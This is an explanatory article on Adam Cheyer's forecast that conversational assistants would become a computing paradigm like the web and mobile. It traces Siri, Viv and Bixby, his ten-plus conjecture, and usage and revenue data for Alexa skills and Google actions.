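# Adam Cheyer's forecast that conversational assistants would succeed the web and mobile apps

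## What Cheyer predicted, and why

A conversational assistant, such as Apple's Siri, Amazon's Alexa or ChatGPT, is software that answers or carries out requests made in ordinary speech or text. Adam Cheyer, who co-created Siri, has argued for years that an assistant open to services from every business would become as important a way of using computers as the web and the smartphone.

Cheyer began working on conversational assistants as a researcher at SRI International, a nonprofit institute in California. He co-founded the start-up Siri, which Apple bought in 2010, and he left Apple in June 2012. He then founded Viv Labs with two colleagues from Siri to build a second assistant. Samsung bought Viv Labs in 2016, for around $215 million according to VentureBeat, and Cheyer then worked on Samsung's assistant, Bixby. Airbnb acquired a later company of his, GamePlanner.AI, and made him vice president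 of AI experience, a job he left around mid-2025.

### One assistant for every service

In 1993 people loaded software onto personal computers from disks, and Cheyer had not yet seen a web browser. He supposed that content and services would someday sit on computers all over the world, and that people would need a way to find and use them. As he recalled in Masters of Scale's *Hey Siri, who made you?*, he pictured an assistant and did not think of linked pages. The assistant would work out what a user's request meant and use its record of where every service was to send each part to the right one. It would then collect the results, present them and learn from the exchange. The providers would not have to know about one another in advance, because the assistant would connect their services.

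He built a first version at SRI that year with a few colleagues. His story has changed little since at least November 2012, when he told it to Brandeis University's student newspaper, The Justice, for *Developing artificial intelligence* (2012). Five years later, in The Justice's *Hey Siri, Tell Us About Your Creator* (2017), he still wanted an "essentially Siri-run internet". The forecast came later than the 1993 idea, which had no date attached and which Cheyer could hardly have compared with a web he had not seen.

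The idea of a software assistant was not new either. Marc Weber's *Secrets of Siri*, a history for the Computer History Museum, goes back to 1968, when the computing pioneers J.C.R. Licklider and Robert Taylor described OLIVER, a program that would run on the network and handle minor matters for its owner. In 1990 a group left Apple to found General Magic, which aimed to build software agents that could order lunch or find the best airline reservation, but the hardware of the time was inadequate. Capable people had hoped for such an assistant for 25 years before Cheyer built his first one, which is a reason for some caution about any predicted date for its arrival.

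Cheyer's assistant was to handle two sorts of request, "I want to know this" and "I want to do that", and much of his later argument depends on the difference. Knowing draws on stored information, such as a search index or the text a language model was trained on. Doing needs a live connection to a company's systems so that the assistant can check that a table is free, prove who is asking and complete the booking. A 2013 alumni profile, Brandeis University's *Serious About Siri*, already gives the founders' term for the second kind of system, a "do-engine", in contrast to a search engine. People mix the two sorts of request without noticing. Cheyer's example, in Info-Tech Research Group's *Siri Creator*, is a request to book a table at the restaurant that a certain football player from Pittsburgh owns. The assistant must first know which restaurant that is, and then make the booking through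 the restaurant's booking service. An assistant can know a great deal about a business without its agreement, but in Cheyer's view it needs the business to take part if it is to do things reliably.

### The argument from history

Cheyer's case for a coming shift rests on earlier ones. On a panel in May 2016 he remarked that a new way of interacting with devices had come along every ten years, from desktops to the web to mobile, and that the time was right for the assistant. Robohub's *Is Viv the one assistant to rule all robots?* (2016) reported this, with quotations edited for clarity. In a talk in New York, which CCW Digital's *Samsung VP of research and development on voice as the next UI* covered, he filled in the sequence. The personal computer of the 1980s, with its mouse and icons, let people who were not software developers use a machine. The browser followed ten years later, and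 the iPhone nearly a decade after that. (The article carries no date, but it places the launch of a new version of Bixby in the previous year, which makes it 2019.)

Cheyer's case for assistants in particular rests on the limit each shift removed. With a personal computer, he told Info-Tech Research Group, people were stuck at a desk with whatever software they had loaded. The web gave them software from all over the world, but they were still at the desk. The phone freed them from the desk. Speech would let them use software when they cannot look at a screen, such as while driving or washing dishes.

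The web fits this pattern poorly because, by Cheyer's own account, it increased the amount of software available but didn't bring computing to new places or moments. A typed conversation also occupies the hands and eyes as fully as an app does, so the reasoning about spare moments supports spoken assistants but not typed ones. Cheyer gives another reason that applies to both, which is that no screen, however big, can hold everything a person might want from it. His rule for designers is that people should touch what is on the screen and ask for what is off it, so language adds to the graphical interface rather than replacing it.

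The last step in Cheyer's argument is that an assistant will need an ecosystem, meaning the tools, marketplace and business terms that let outside companies offer services through it. He draws this from the iPhone, which came with Apple's own apps, and a year later the App Store let developers in every industry add theirs. If users had been limited to the apps that came with the phone, Cheyer said in New York, "we would not have had the mobile paradigm shift". The business terms matter as much as the tools, because a restaurant-booking site or a taxi company wants to show its brand, keep its own relationship with the customer and have some control over how its service looks, as the web and the phone allowed.

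The App Store is a good precedent for what an ecosystem can do, but a poor guide to how one starts, because Apple had already sold iPhones for a year before the store opened. Popular Science's *New Tech Startup Is Poised To Disrupt The Personal Assistant Market*, from June 2016, noted the difficulty when Cheyer's co-founder Dag Kittlaus made the same comparison for Viv: developers will not build for an assistant without an audience, and an assistant without their services will not attract one. An assistant can also gather a very large audience through knowing alone, which doesn't require businesses to provide services, but its popularity would not test Cheyer's third step.

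### What would count as a paradigm

Cheyer gave his fullest definition of a paradigm on 20 September 2017, on a panel in San Francisco with product managers from Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Siri, hosted the panel. VentureBeat reported that he meant "every connected business will be transformed", as the web and the iPhone had transformed them, and that every connected user would do a significant part of their computing through it.

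Cheyer's definition gives no number for either condition, and no technology could literally satisfy the word "every". The practical standard is the web and the smartphone, which Cheyer named as technologies that meet the definition. If hundreds of millions of people set timers by voice or ask a chatbot questions all day, that is evidence only about the second condition, because the first depends on what happens to businesses.

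He then said that achieving this was "doable in the next two to three years", meaning by some time between September 2019 and September 2020. "Doable" is softer than "certain", but he was talking about the paradigm in the full sense he had just defined. He added that the assistants could be smarter, but that the existing technology was "capable enough" to carry people into a decade of relying on them. This matters for any verdict on the forecast, because it shows that in 2017 Cheyer thought the necessary technology already existed and was not waiting for a breakthrough in AI.

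He also expected the market to narrow. Microsoft and Intel had dominated the personal computer, and Google and Amazon the web. He wanted a small number of assistants to dominate in the same way, while treating outside services the same as their makers' own. Some of this is more preference than prediction ("I want one assistant on every device"), and the two goals are in tension, because a company that dominates a market has a strong incentive to favor its own services. On the same panel, Jordi Ribas, who led the product team for Microsoft's assistant Cortana, instead imagined specialized assistants that call on one another, with Alexa best for shopping on Amazon and Cortana best for Microsoft's office software.

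### The ten-plus conjecture

More recently, Cheyer has replaced the ten-year interval with a rule he calls the ten-plus theory, or conjecture, in which each interval between paradigms is a year longer than the one before. He holds that paradigm changes are slowing down slightly, even though people say that technology is moving faster and faster.

| Starting point | Interval | Result | What arrives |
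|---|---|---|---|
| 1984, the Macintosh | 10 + 1 years | 1995 | The web, with Netscape and Internet Explorer |
| 1995 | 10 + 2 years | 2007 | The iPhone |
| 2008, the App Store | 10 + 3 years | 2021 | The conversational assistant |
| 2021 | 10 + 4 years | 2035 | Augmented reality |

The evidence for this is thin. Three past dates give only two intervals, 11 and 12 years, so the claim that intervals grow by a year rests on a single difference. The claim also depends on which dates are chosen. Cheyer mentions an earlier browser, Mosaic, and dates it to 1994. Starting the web there would make the intervals 10 and 13 years, a growth of three years instead of one.

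The second interval ends in 2007 with the iPhone, but the third begins in 2008 with the App Store. Cheyer says he puts the mobile shift "right on that border". If the third interval also began in 2007, the nth shift after the Macintosh would fall in 1984 + 10n + n(n + 1)/2, which gives 1995, 2007, 2020 and 2034. If the App Store is the better marker, the gap from 1995 is 13 years, not the 12 that the rule requires. One year is a small difference over such a span, but it matters here because the rule makes each interval only one year longer than the last.

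Counting 2021 as a correct prediction also requires a generous reading, because no assistant that Cheyer names came out that year. He uses the midpoint between two OpenAI releases: GPT-3, a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text to produce language), in June 2020, and ChatGPT, on 30 November 2022. That midpoint falls around the start of September 2021. He dates the other shifts from products that ordinary people could buy or use, and by that standard this shift dates from ChatGPT's release, about a year after the end of 2021. That would still be a good result for a forecast made a decade ahead. Cheyer may have been nearly right about the timing without foreseeing the technology, since he told Info-Tech Research Group that the latest AI goes beyond what he thought he would see in his lifetime.

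He predicts that augmented reality, in which glasses or contact lenses add images to what the wearer sees, will go mainstream in 2035. He compares today's headsets, such as the Apple Vision Pro, to early Siri: they make people want the technology but aren't yet good enough to satisfy them. He supports the 2035 date with an argument besides the arithmetic: batteries need to improve, and nobody can yet keep a virtual object firmly in place as the wearer moves around it. He thinks solving those problems will take about ten years.

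### What he said, and when

How impressive Cheyer's forecast of 2021 is depends on when he first made it. The key claim comes from Jones-Dilworth's *Q&A with Adam Cheyer*, in which Cheyer recalls predicting in 2013 that a conversational interface would be as important as the web and mobile "around 2020-2022". The interview is undated, but it treats GPT-4 as new and describes Cheyer as having just performed magic at the Magic Castle in Los Angeles, a performance that Wombatech, a copy of his personal site, dates to February 2023. The recollection therefore dates from 2023, after ChatGPT had appeared.

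No known public statement from 2013 to 2016 names those years. In October 2013 Cheyer spoke at a festival in Europe. Pioneers' *The end of search as we know it* reports that he compared assistants to the web of 1994, promising but early, and gives no year for their arrival. 9to5Mac noted that in August 2014 the Viv team could not say when it might be ready to launch. The ten-year rhythm came from the May 2016 panel, which gave no deadline. Cheyer and his Siri co-founders recorded an oral history with the Computer History Museum in 2013, but on condition that it stay unpublished until they agreed to its release, so any forecast they made there was not public for more than a decade.

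The remaining statements are easier to date. UCLA Samueli's *Alumnus Adam Cheyer, UCLA Optimist on "Life In the Future"* (2017) is dated May of that year. BigSpeak's *EP02 Adam Cheyer* (2018) is an interview from about October 2017, since Cheyer says Samsung's developer conference is a week away. In September 2019, Cheyer (2019) conceded in *Can an AI assistant be as important as the web* that assistants were not yet a global paradigm. The Info-Tech Research Group interview is from 2025, because it refers to 1993 as 32 years ago. The Masters of Scale interview refers to 1993 as 33 years ago, and the host asks about plans for the new year, which suggests the turn of 2025 to 2026.

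| When | What Cheyer said | Target year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | Siri is "just scratching the surface" | None | The Justice |
| October 2013 | Assistants are where the web was in 1994 | None | Pioneers |
| 2013, as recalled in 2023 | A conversational interface will match the web and mobile | 2020–2022 | Jones-Dilworth |
| May 2016 | Paradigms come every ten years; the assistant is next | None | Robohub |
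| May 2017 | An assistant will become the next major interface paradigm | None | UCLA Samueli |
| September 2017 | The full paradigm is "doable" in two to three years | 2019–2020 | VentureBeat |
| About October 2017 | Viv Labs will make the Siri vision as important as the internet and mobile | None | BigSpeak |
| September 2019 | Assistants are not yet a global paradigm | None | Cheyer |
| 2025 | Ten-plus conjecture | 2021; 2035 for augmented reality | Info-Tech Research Group |
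| Turn of 2025–26 | Ten-plus conjecture again | 2021; 2035 for augmented reality | Masters of Scale |

Cheyer says he had been predicting 2021 for more than a decade, and he may well have been, in unrecorded talks and meetings. But the only deadline on public record before ChatGPT is the one from September 2017, which is the earlier and bolder of the two. It was also harder to meet, because in 2017 he was predicting when businesses and users would already have changed their ways. In the ten-plus conjecture, 2021 marks only a beginning, and he now allows until 2035 for the technology to mature. His favorite comparison has barely changed. In 2013 he compared assistants to the web of 1994, and in 2025 he compared ChatGPT to the web of 1995, with its static pages and bad interfaces.

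## Siri, Viv and Bixby: Cheyer's own attempts

Cheyer has had two chances to build the assistant he predicted, first with Siri and then with the version of Samsung's Bixby that used Viv's technology. Each time, a phone maker decided how much of the design to release. Both systems could complete tasks through other companies' services, so they provide evidence about whether such an assistant could be built and whether building one was enough for it to succeed the web and mobile apps.

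### From SRI's software agents to the Siri app

The assistant Cheyer imagined in 1993 needed a way for programs to work together without containing information about one another. He and his colleagues at SRI called their solution the Open Agent Architecture. *The open agent architecture*, a 1999 paper by David Martin, Cheyer and Douglas Moran, describes a community of programs, or agents, that each supply a description of what they can do. A central program called a facilitator receives requests and passes each one to the agents whose descriptions match. A person or agent can make a request without specifying which agents should handle it, where they are or how many are needed. Developers could also "wrap" older programs to make them work as agents. Agents could follow standing instructions as well. SRI's *How agents took computing to a new era* gives the example of a daily reminder at 2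 pm.

From 2003 SRI led a much larger project, CALO, to build an office assistant that learned from its user. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid for it. According to HuffPost's January 2013 history of Siri, CALO cost $150 million and involved 500 people, and Cheyer worked on joining the output of 27 teams into one assistant. The assistant could reschedule a meeting when a colleague canceled, or gather and rank the documents for a meeting. But its parts used eleven programming languages. In *Modeling Human-Agent Interaction with Active Ontologies* (2007), Guzzoni, Baur and Cheyer judged CALO too complex for any single developer to use, which would be a serious defect in a system meant for every business.

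Their alternative was the Active Ontology. An ordinary ontology is a formal map of a subject. For example, it might show that a meeting has a time, a place, a topic and some people. In an Active Ontology, each item on the map also has rules attached, so the map itself can interpret requests and act on them. A developer could add a new item by filling in forms and drawing a line to connect it.

The prototype in the 2007 paper arranged meetings by instant message and email, but the same method would work for booking a restaurant. If someone says, "Book an Italian restaurant for tomorrow at seven," speech recognition software first turns the sound into text. Each of the lowest items on the map then checks the words for one kind of information and scores any match. One finds a cuisine, "Italian", and another turns "tomorrow at seven" into a date and time. The item for a reservation collects these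 pieces. If the words might also fit another task, a higher item picks the interpretation with the best score. The map also marks which details are required, so the assistant asks for the number of people, which the user hasn't mentioned.

Next, a broker calls the services. It does the job of the older facilitator and keeps a register of providers. When it needs information, it calls several providers at once and merges their answers, so a list of restaurants can draw on reviews, menus and maps. When an action should happen only once, such as making a reservation, it tries one provider at a time until one confirms success.

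If the user now says "make it eight", the map still holds the cuisine, the day and the number of people, so the assistant only has to replace the time. Once the booking has gone through, the restaurant's booking service must also allow the change and have a table free at eight.

The Siri app came out on 4 February 2010, for the iPhone 3GS only, according to Xconomy's *The Story of Siri, from Birth at SRI to Acquisition by Apple*. It drew on 42 web services, by HuffPost's count, and could buy tickets, reserve tables and call taxis without the user opening anything else. At a conference that year, Tom Gruber, the third co-founder, asked it for a romantic Italian restaurant near his office, and the answer combined information from eight services, including Yelp, Google Maps and OpenTable.

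Siri took a commission whenever someone bought something through the app. Weber explains that advertisers pay for a chance to tempt people into spending money, while a hotel could pay far more for a completed booking. Businesses had a reason to take part because they paid only for results. But commissions also gave the assistant's owner a reason to recommend whichever business paid most, which is hard to reconcile with Cheyer's wish that an assistant treat all services alike.

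The app did not last long enough to test any of this. News of Apple's purchase broke on 28 April, less than three months after the release, so nobody learned whether commissions could support the company. The founders thought their design could take in hundreds of thousands of services, but the start-up had chosen the 42 in the app itself, and Siri never reached the stage where any business could add itself.

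### What Apple kept and dropped

Apple relaunched Siri in October 2011 as part of the iPhone. It kept the conversational style, made the system work for millions of people, and added a voice, several languages and access to about a dozen of Apple's own tools for tasks such as scheduling a meeting or checking the weather. But Apple disconnected Siri from most of its outside services, HuffPost reported, and users could not reserve a restaurant table through it again until 2012. Apple had also canceled a deal with Verizon, which had planned to make Siri a default app on its new Android phones. As a result, Siri became an assistant for Apple's phones that worked mostly with Apple's software.

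Cheyer says this was supposed to be only the first stage. He told Info-Tech Research Group that the Siri team and Steve Jobs had agreed to start with about 15 built-in functions and open Siri to outside developers a year later, as Apple had done with the iPhone and the App Store. Jobs died on 5 October 2011, the day after the launch, and Cheyer says Apple then dropped the plan.

Other accounts support this only in part. Apple removed the outside services and made Siri exclusive to its own devices before Jobs died, so his death can't explain those decisions, though it may explain why Apple didn't reverse them. The remarks others remember from Jobs are about speech, not a marketplace. In Weber's history, Gruber recalled that Jobs wanted people to be able to use the phone on the go without constantly tapping and typing. Kittlaus told HuffPost that Jobs thought the start-up had solved the problem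 of a speech interface.

HuffPost's history, written only 15 months after the launch, does not mention an agreed opening date and gives more ordinary reasons for the slow progress. A start-up could sign up partners easily, but any deal with Apple needed lawyers and long negotiations. Apple also had to adapt Siri for nearly 100 countries. And the people most likely to argue for the original plan had left. Kittlaus left three weeks after the relaunch, his replacement stayed only ten months, Cheyer left in 2012, and Apple fired Scott Forstall, who ran iPhone software. These departures fit Cheyer's story fairly well, since few people would have been left to defend an informal agreement with Jobs.

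Norman Winarsky, who ran SRI's ventures arm and sat on Siri's board, remembers the original plan differently. In *A Siri creator is surprised by how much Siri still can’t do*, Purtill reports his view that Siri was meant to start as a travel and entertainment concierge, do that job flawlessly and then expand into related areas. If a flight was canceled, Siri would already be looking for another way home when the traveler took out the phone. Apple instead chose an assistant for every part of life, which was harder to perfect. Winarsky and Cheyer agree that Apple changed the plan, but in Winarsky's account the mistake was attempting too much at once, which opening Siri to every developer after a year would hardly have fixed.

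In June 2016 Apple partly opened Siri by announcing SiriKit, a set of tools that let outside apps handle some spoken requests. Apple chose the kinds of request, which at first included sending messages, making payments and booking rides, and defined what information each could contain. A florist could not connect its app, for example, because Apple had made no provision for ordering flowers. SiriKit shows that Apple was willing to admit outside companies after Jobs's death. But it came nearly five years after Apple launched Siri, and it was too narrow to transform "every connected business", Cheyer's first condition for a paradigm.

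### Viv and programs written on request

Cheyer and Kittlaus had meanwhile started again at Viv Labs, aiming to remove a limit that even a fully open Siri would have had. 9to5Mac's *Former Siri team working on radically new virtual personal assistant*, from 2014, gives an example. Siri could check a user's calendar and reserve a table through OpenTable, but it couldn't book a table for the user's next free evening, because nobody had programmed it to combine the two. Viv was supposed to work out such combinations itself. The company hoped to license it to car makers, television makers and websites, possibly for a share of sales rather than a fee.

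Kittlaus gave the first public demonstration of Viv in New York in May 2016. Darrow (2016) reported in *The Makers of Siri Just Previewed ‘Viv’ and It’s Scary Smart* that Kittlaus asked it whether it would be warmer than 70 degrees near the Golden Gate Bridge after 5 pm the next day. Viv had to find the bridge, interpret "after 5 pm tomorrow", fetch a forecast and compare the temperatures. Kittlaus said that Viv had written a 44-step program for this in ten milliseconds. He also had Viv send Cheyer $20 for drinks through Venmo, a payment service.

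Viv's developers called the technique dynamic program generation. With an ordinary assistant, the developer of an outside service writes code for each kind of request, including what to do when the user leaves something out. With Viv's system, and later Bixby's, the developer describes the relevant objects and actions, including each action's inputs and outputs, and then supplies sample sentences marked with their goals. When a request arrives, the system finds a chain of actions that leads from the information the user gave to the goal.

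Coyote Tracks' *Bixby Modeling* explains this with a practice service that sells holidays in space. A user asks to book a zero-gravity resort for two astronauts. The goal is a completed order, which requires a reservation with a particular resort, room type, dates and number of guests. The user has given only the number of guests and a search criterion, zero gravity. So the system writes a program that searches for matching resorts, lets the user choose one, asks for the missing details, makes the reservation and places the order. The developer has written the individual actions but not their sequence. If the user says "with a spa" after a search, the system can narrow the results without any new code.

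Cheyer told VentureBeat in 2019 that booking a flight took around 60 such steps. A step can be as small as converting one company's data into a form another company's service can read. The number of steps shows how much connecting work the developer no longer has to do, but it is a poor measure of how hard or useful a task is (the question about the bridge needed 44).

This method saves rapidly more work as the number of services grows. If developers had to connect every pair of services by hand, 1,000 services would need 1,000 × 999 ÷ 2, or 499,500, connections. If all the services use the same terms for their objects and actions, each needs only one description. Scientific American's *Move Over, Siri* reported that Viv would draw on thousands of online services, while Siri and Microsoft's Cortana could handle about 20 subject areas. Some method of this kind is nearly necessary at that scale.

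### Bixby's marketplace

The first Bixby, released with the Galaxy S8 phone in March 2017, was separate from Viv's system and mainly controlled the phone. The version built on Viv's technology arrived on the Galaxy Note9 in August 2018. That November, Samsung gave outside developers the tools to make their own services, which it calls capsules. SlashGear's *Samsung opens Bixby to developers in scalable AI platform play* noted that Samsung used the same tools itself. A marketplace for capsules opened in 2019, and early ones included Spotify, Uber, Yelp and Google Maps.

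Cheyer told VentureBeat that if a new user said, "Get me a ride to San Francisco," Bixby would reply that the user had not enabled a ride provider yet and would show several from the marketplace. The user could try one or more and choose a default. After that, Samsung explained, ride requests that didn't name a company would go to the default. The user could still name a different company for a single trip. To let Bixby pay, the user could connect an existing Uber account with its stored card.

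This arrangement dealt with two problems. People forget the names of voice services and so never use them, and an assistant that receives a general request will normally use its maker's own service. Roger Kibbe, who recruited developers for Bixby, gave the weather as an example in Samsung Developers' 2020 podcast *Season 1, Episode 4*. He had made an outside capsule called Big Sky the default, so it answered every weather question in place of Samsung's own. By then Bixby offered this choice in about 20 categories. Samsung kept some influence over what people found, since it planned to feature developers in its partner program prominently in the marketplace.

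Bixby came closer to Cheyer's forecast than any other system he worked on. He told VentureBeat that the long-term plan was for most of the business and user traffic to go to outside companies. Samsung does not seem to have published any figure showing how close Bixby came to that goal.

VentureBeat put the number of devices with Bixby at over 500 million in 2019, although Samsung's executive vice president, Eui-Suk Chung, gave a figure of more than 160 million at the company's developer conference that October. (The two may have counted different versions of Bixby.) But the research firm Ovum, which VentureBeat cited, estimated that only 6% of Americans used Bixby in November 2018, compared with 24% for Alexa and 20% for Google Assistant.

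The expansion Cheyer had promised was slow. In 2019 he said that Samsung had committed, both to him and publicly, to putting Bixby on other companies' devices, and that this would happen "next year or sometime soon". In 2020 Kibbe said that Bixby still ran only on Samsung devices and that the marketplace worked only on phones, with televisions, watches and appliances to follow that year. An undated copy of Bixby's developer website invites device manufacturers to integrate Bixby's commands with their products, which may mean only that Bixby can control those products. The copy also says that developers can still publish capsules. The marketplace's later history is unclear, but it did not grow into anything comparable to the App Store.

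### Why Bixby did not catch on

Cheyer told Info-Tech Research Group that Bixby had, to some extent, solved the three problems he cared about: combining speech with a screen, combining knowledge with the ability to act, and giving outside companies an ecosystem. He blamed its commercial failure on "various marketing reasons". Weber gives this some support, noting that Samsung promoted its assistant less aggressively than Apple had promoted Siri.

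The Ovum estimate is weaker evidence against Cheyer's design than it looks. Ovum made it three months after the new Bixby appeared, when that version was available on only one phone and the marketplace had not yet opened. Most of the people Ovum counted must have been using the older Bixby, which Cheyer's team had not designed. Still, the estimate shows that the marketplace began with a small audience, which made it less attractive to developers.

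But some of Bixby's trouble came from decisions that went beyond marketing. Cheyer thought an assistant had to be on every device to attract enough businesses, but Samsung kept Bixby on its own devices. Samsung's phones also ran Google's Android and came with Google Assistant, so many potential Bixby users had a more popular rival on the same phone. Better advertising might have persuaded some of them to switch, but it would not have made Bixby available to people who owned other brands.

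The product was also less complete than Cheyer's later verdict suggests. He told VentureBeat in 2019 that most requests still stayed within one capsule and that Bixby had only a limited ability to combine several. Yet combining them had been the central promise of his work and had made Viv's demonstration impressive. In the first version of the marketplace, a company such as Ticketmaster could sell its usual goods through Bixby, but developers could not yet sell capsules or charge subscriptions for them.

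Poor language understanding may also have held the assistants back. The investment bank Piper Jaffray tested Siri in December 2012 and found that it understood 91% of queries but answered only 77% correctly, HuffPost reported. That failure rate is a much bigger problem when an assistant is spending money than when it is reporting the weather. The technology had improved by 2020, but Kibbe still described voice assistants as at the stage of "barking commands" and said that developers had to anticipate the different ways people might phrase a request. Dynamic program generation could not solve this problem because it starts only after the system has understood what the user wants. If poor understanding was the main obstacle, Cheyer's design may have been sound but early, and he was wrong to say in 2017 that the existing technology was "capable enough".

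Marketing probably held Bixby back, but it is unlikely to have been the main reason. Alexa and Google Assistant had far more users, yet Cheyer observed in 2019 that very little of their use went to outside developers.

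## Alexa, Google Assistant and their rivals in the 2010s

Amazon introduced Alexa in 2014 with the Echo, a voice-controlled speaker. Google Assistant followed in 2016, on phones as well as speakers. Both attracted a large audience, which Bixby never did, so they are a better test of Cheyer's 2017 forecast that assistants would become a paradigm on the scale of the web by 2019 or 2020. By then assistants were widespread and many owners used them every day, but mostly for a few simple tasks. Owners largely ignored the tens of thousands of services that outside developers had built.

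### How many people had one

In a Pew Research Center survey from the spring of 2017, 46% of American adults said they used a voice assistant (Olmstead, 2017, *Nearly half of Americans use digital voice assistants, mostly on their smartphones*). Some 42% used one on a phone, and only 8% on a stand-alone device such as the Echo. Most users had therefore not bought a device for its assistant; the assistant came with a phone they wanted for other reasons. The 46% includes both people who occasionally dictated a text message and people who used Siri throughout the day.

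Smart speakers are better evidence of demand because someone had to buy them. *The Smart Audio Report Winter 2019* (2020), from NPR and Edison Research, found that 24% of American adults, or around 60 million people, owned one, based on a telephone survey of about 1,000 adults around New Year 2020. In January 2017, an earlier Edison survey had put ownership at 7%. Most of the growth came during 2017, when ownership reached 18%. It then rose by three points a year, about the same as the survey's margin of error (3.1 points, according to National Public Media). The number of speakers in American homes grew faster, from 67 million to 157 million in two years, partly because households that already had one bought more.

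A third of owners said they used their speaker several times a day, and another 27% nearly every day. Since 24% of adults owned a speaker, about 14% of adults used one at least nearly every day. In the same survey, 54% of adults had ever used voice commands, and 24% of those used them nearly every day, which gives a similar figure of 13%. That is a respectable result for a product only five years old, but it falls well short of "every connected user".

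### What they used it for

Surveys depend on people's memories, so household logs are better evidence of use. Tawfiq Ammari, then a doctoral candidate at the University of Michigan, collected such logs with researchers from Mozilla and Yahoo for *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019). The participants, 82 Alexa users and 88 Google Home users, shared their devices' command histories after removing personal information. The logs held 259,164 commands given between May 2015 and August 2017.

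Mozilla reported that Alexa users gave an average of 18.2 commands a day on days when they used the device, and Google Home users gave 23.2. The median for Google Home was only 10, so a few heavy users pulled the average up. The three biggest categories on both devices were music, search and controlling household equipment, mostly lights, which made up about 17% of commands on Alexa and 10% on Google Home. People also asked for jokes, weather reports, timers and alarms. The participants were early buyers willing to share their logs, so the average household probably used its speaker less.

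Amazon's later records suggest the same. Anand (2021), in *Alexa, Why Are You Still Here?*, described internal planning documents from 2018 to 2021 that Bloomberg Businessweek had seen. According to Neowin, they indicated that most people only played music, set timers or switched lights on and off, and that most found every feature they would ever use within three hours. Anand reported that in some years, 15% to 25% of new Alexa users had stopped using it by the second week. Amazon strongly disputed Bloomberg's account, according to *Alexa Faces Uphill Battle to Hold User Interest* (2021), from the voice technology news site Voicebot. Even on the disputed figures, at least three-quarters of new users were still using Alexa in the second week.

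Some of this everyday use did go to third-party services in the ordinary sense, and they did well. NPR and Edison Research also published figures from a 2019 survey of how more than 4,000 Americans divided their listening time. On smart speakers, AM and FM radio accounted for 24% of it, Pandora for 12% and Spotify for 9%, while Amazon's own streaming accounted for 15%. Many of the lights that people switched by voice also came from other manufacturers.

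The assistants' makers had chosen to support music and lighting directly, so a person could ask for a song or turn off the kitchen light without first finding a new service. But Cheyer's forecast covered every connected business, including those that Amazon and Google did not support directly.

### Many skills, few customers

Those other businesses could build what Amazon calls a skill and Google called an action. Alexa had about 7,000 skills in January 2017 and more than 50,000 by November 2018, when VentureBeat observed that there still wasn't "a single killer bot" that people everywhere had adopted. Amazon announced in September 2019 that the total had passed 100,000. But growth in the United States had already slowed sharply, as Voicebot reported in *New Alexa Skill Data Show New U.S. Skills Launched in 2019 Fall* (2020).

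| United States | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults owning any smart speaker, at year end | 18% | 21% | 24% |
| New Alexa skills per day | 51.3 | 85.0 | 38.2 |

The same fall occurred in Britain and Germany, though Spain and Italy, where Amazon had introduced the Echo only in October 2018, were growing quickly. Voicebot attributed much of the decline to Amazon's decision to cut the prizes and monthly payments it used to attract developers. Two developers gave less discouraging explanations. One said that skills had more features and took longer to build, and the other said that hobbyists had finished experimenting. Still, developers would have needed Amazon's rewards less if skills had been attracting many paying customers.

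The available figures show low use of voice apps. VoiceLabs, a start-up that measured them, reported in January 2017 that only 31% of Alexa skills had more than one customer review. Someone who tried a voice app on Alexa or Google Assistant had a 3% chance of being active in the second week, according to Fortune's *Amazon Echo and Google Home Face Hurdles in Voice App Retention* (2017). Voicebot's *Voice App Retention Doubled In 9 Months According to VoiceLabs Data* (2017) reported that the rate had risen above 6% by September.

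Phone apps retained users better than skills did, but by less than one might expect. ETCentric's *Alexa, Google Assistant Beset by Zombie Apps, Low Retention* put apps' retention after a week at 13% on Android and 11% on the iPhone. The app stores flourished even though most people abandon most apps. A skill's low retention would have mattered less if enough people had tried it.

The Information, a technology news site, reported that Amazon earned $1.4 million from purchases inside Alexa skills in the first ten months of 2019, against a target of $5.5 million. Because Amazon kept 30% of each sale, Voicebot calculated in *Amazon Brings in $1.4 Million in 2019 of Alexa Skill Revenue* (2019) that customers spent about $4.7 million in all. That averages $47 for each of the 100,000 skills, though most probably had nothing to sell. By comparison, app purchases from Apple and Google came to more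 than $71 billion in 2018.

Besides offering purchases inside skills, a business could use a skill to sell ordinary goods and take payment through a linked account. Dave Limp, who ran Amazon's devices business, said in September 2019 that "billions of dollars" a year were flowing through Alexa to other companies. His total included sales of Alexa-compatible devices, such as light bulbs and speakers, which could account for most of it. *2019 Alexa Developer Year in Review*, an Amazon publication (Cutsinger, 2019), reported that engagement with skills had more than doubled since 2018 and that some developers made six figures a year. It gave no starting figure for engagement, so skills could still have made up a tiny share of Alexa's use.

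Shopping on Amazon by voice is a useful comparison because Amazon had a strong incentive to make it easy. The Information reported in August 2018 that only 2% of Alexa devices had been used to make a purchase from Amazon that year, and that 90% of people who tried it did not try again. Amazon told Quartz that it disagreed with the figures but offered no others (*Almost no Alexa owners have bought anything with their voice*, 2018). It later announced that voice orders in the 2018 holiday season had tripled from the year before, but again did not give the number of orders (Reisinger, *Amazon Says Alexa Voice Shopping Tripled During 2018 Holiday Season*, 2018).

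Surveys had suggested far more voice shopping. MarTech's *Amazon internal data suggest ‘voice-commerce’ virtually nonexistent* (2018) cited a September 2017 survey by NPR and Edison in which 57% of speaker owners said they had ordered something with the device. The two figures measure different things, since the 2% covers only purchases from Amazon in part of one year. Even so, the gap is large enough to make survey answers about voice shopping hard to trust.

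Cheyer's own assessment fits this evidence. In 2019 he told VentureBeat that, despite tens of thousands of skills and actions, "very little usage goes to third-party developers". He was promoting Bixby as the alternative, but the reported figures on retention and sales make his remark believable. According to the abstract of his talk on 11 September 2019, assistants were used billions of times a week on more than a billion devices but were "not yet a global paradigm". His two-to-three-year forecast then had a year left to run, and it did not come true in that time.

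### Google's retreat and Amazon's losses

Google eventually gave up on separate voice apps. On 13 June 2022, Rebecca Nathenson announced in *Helping Developers Create Meaningful Voice Interactions with Android* that Google would end Conversational Actions, its program for third-party voice services, a year later. It would concentrate instead on App Actions, which let people use voice commands with Android apps. Google's *Conversational Actions sunset overview* gives 13 June 2023 as the closing date and lists smart-home and media services among those that would continue.

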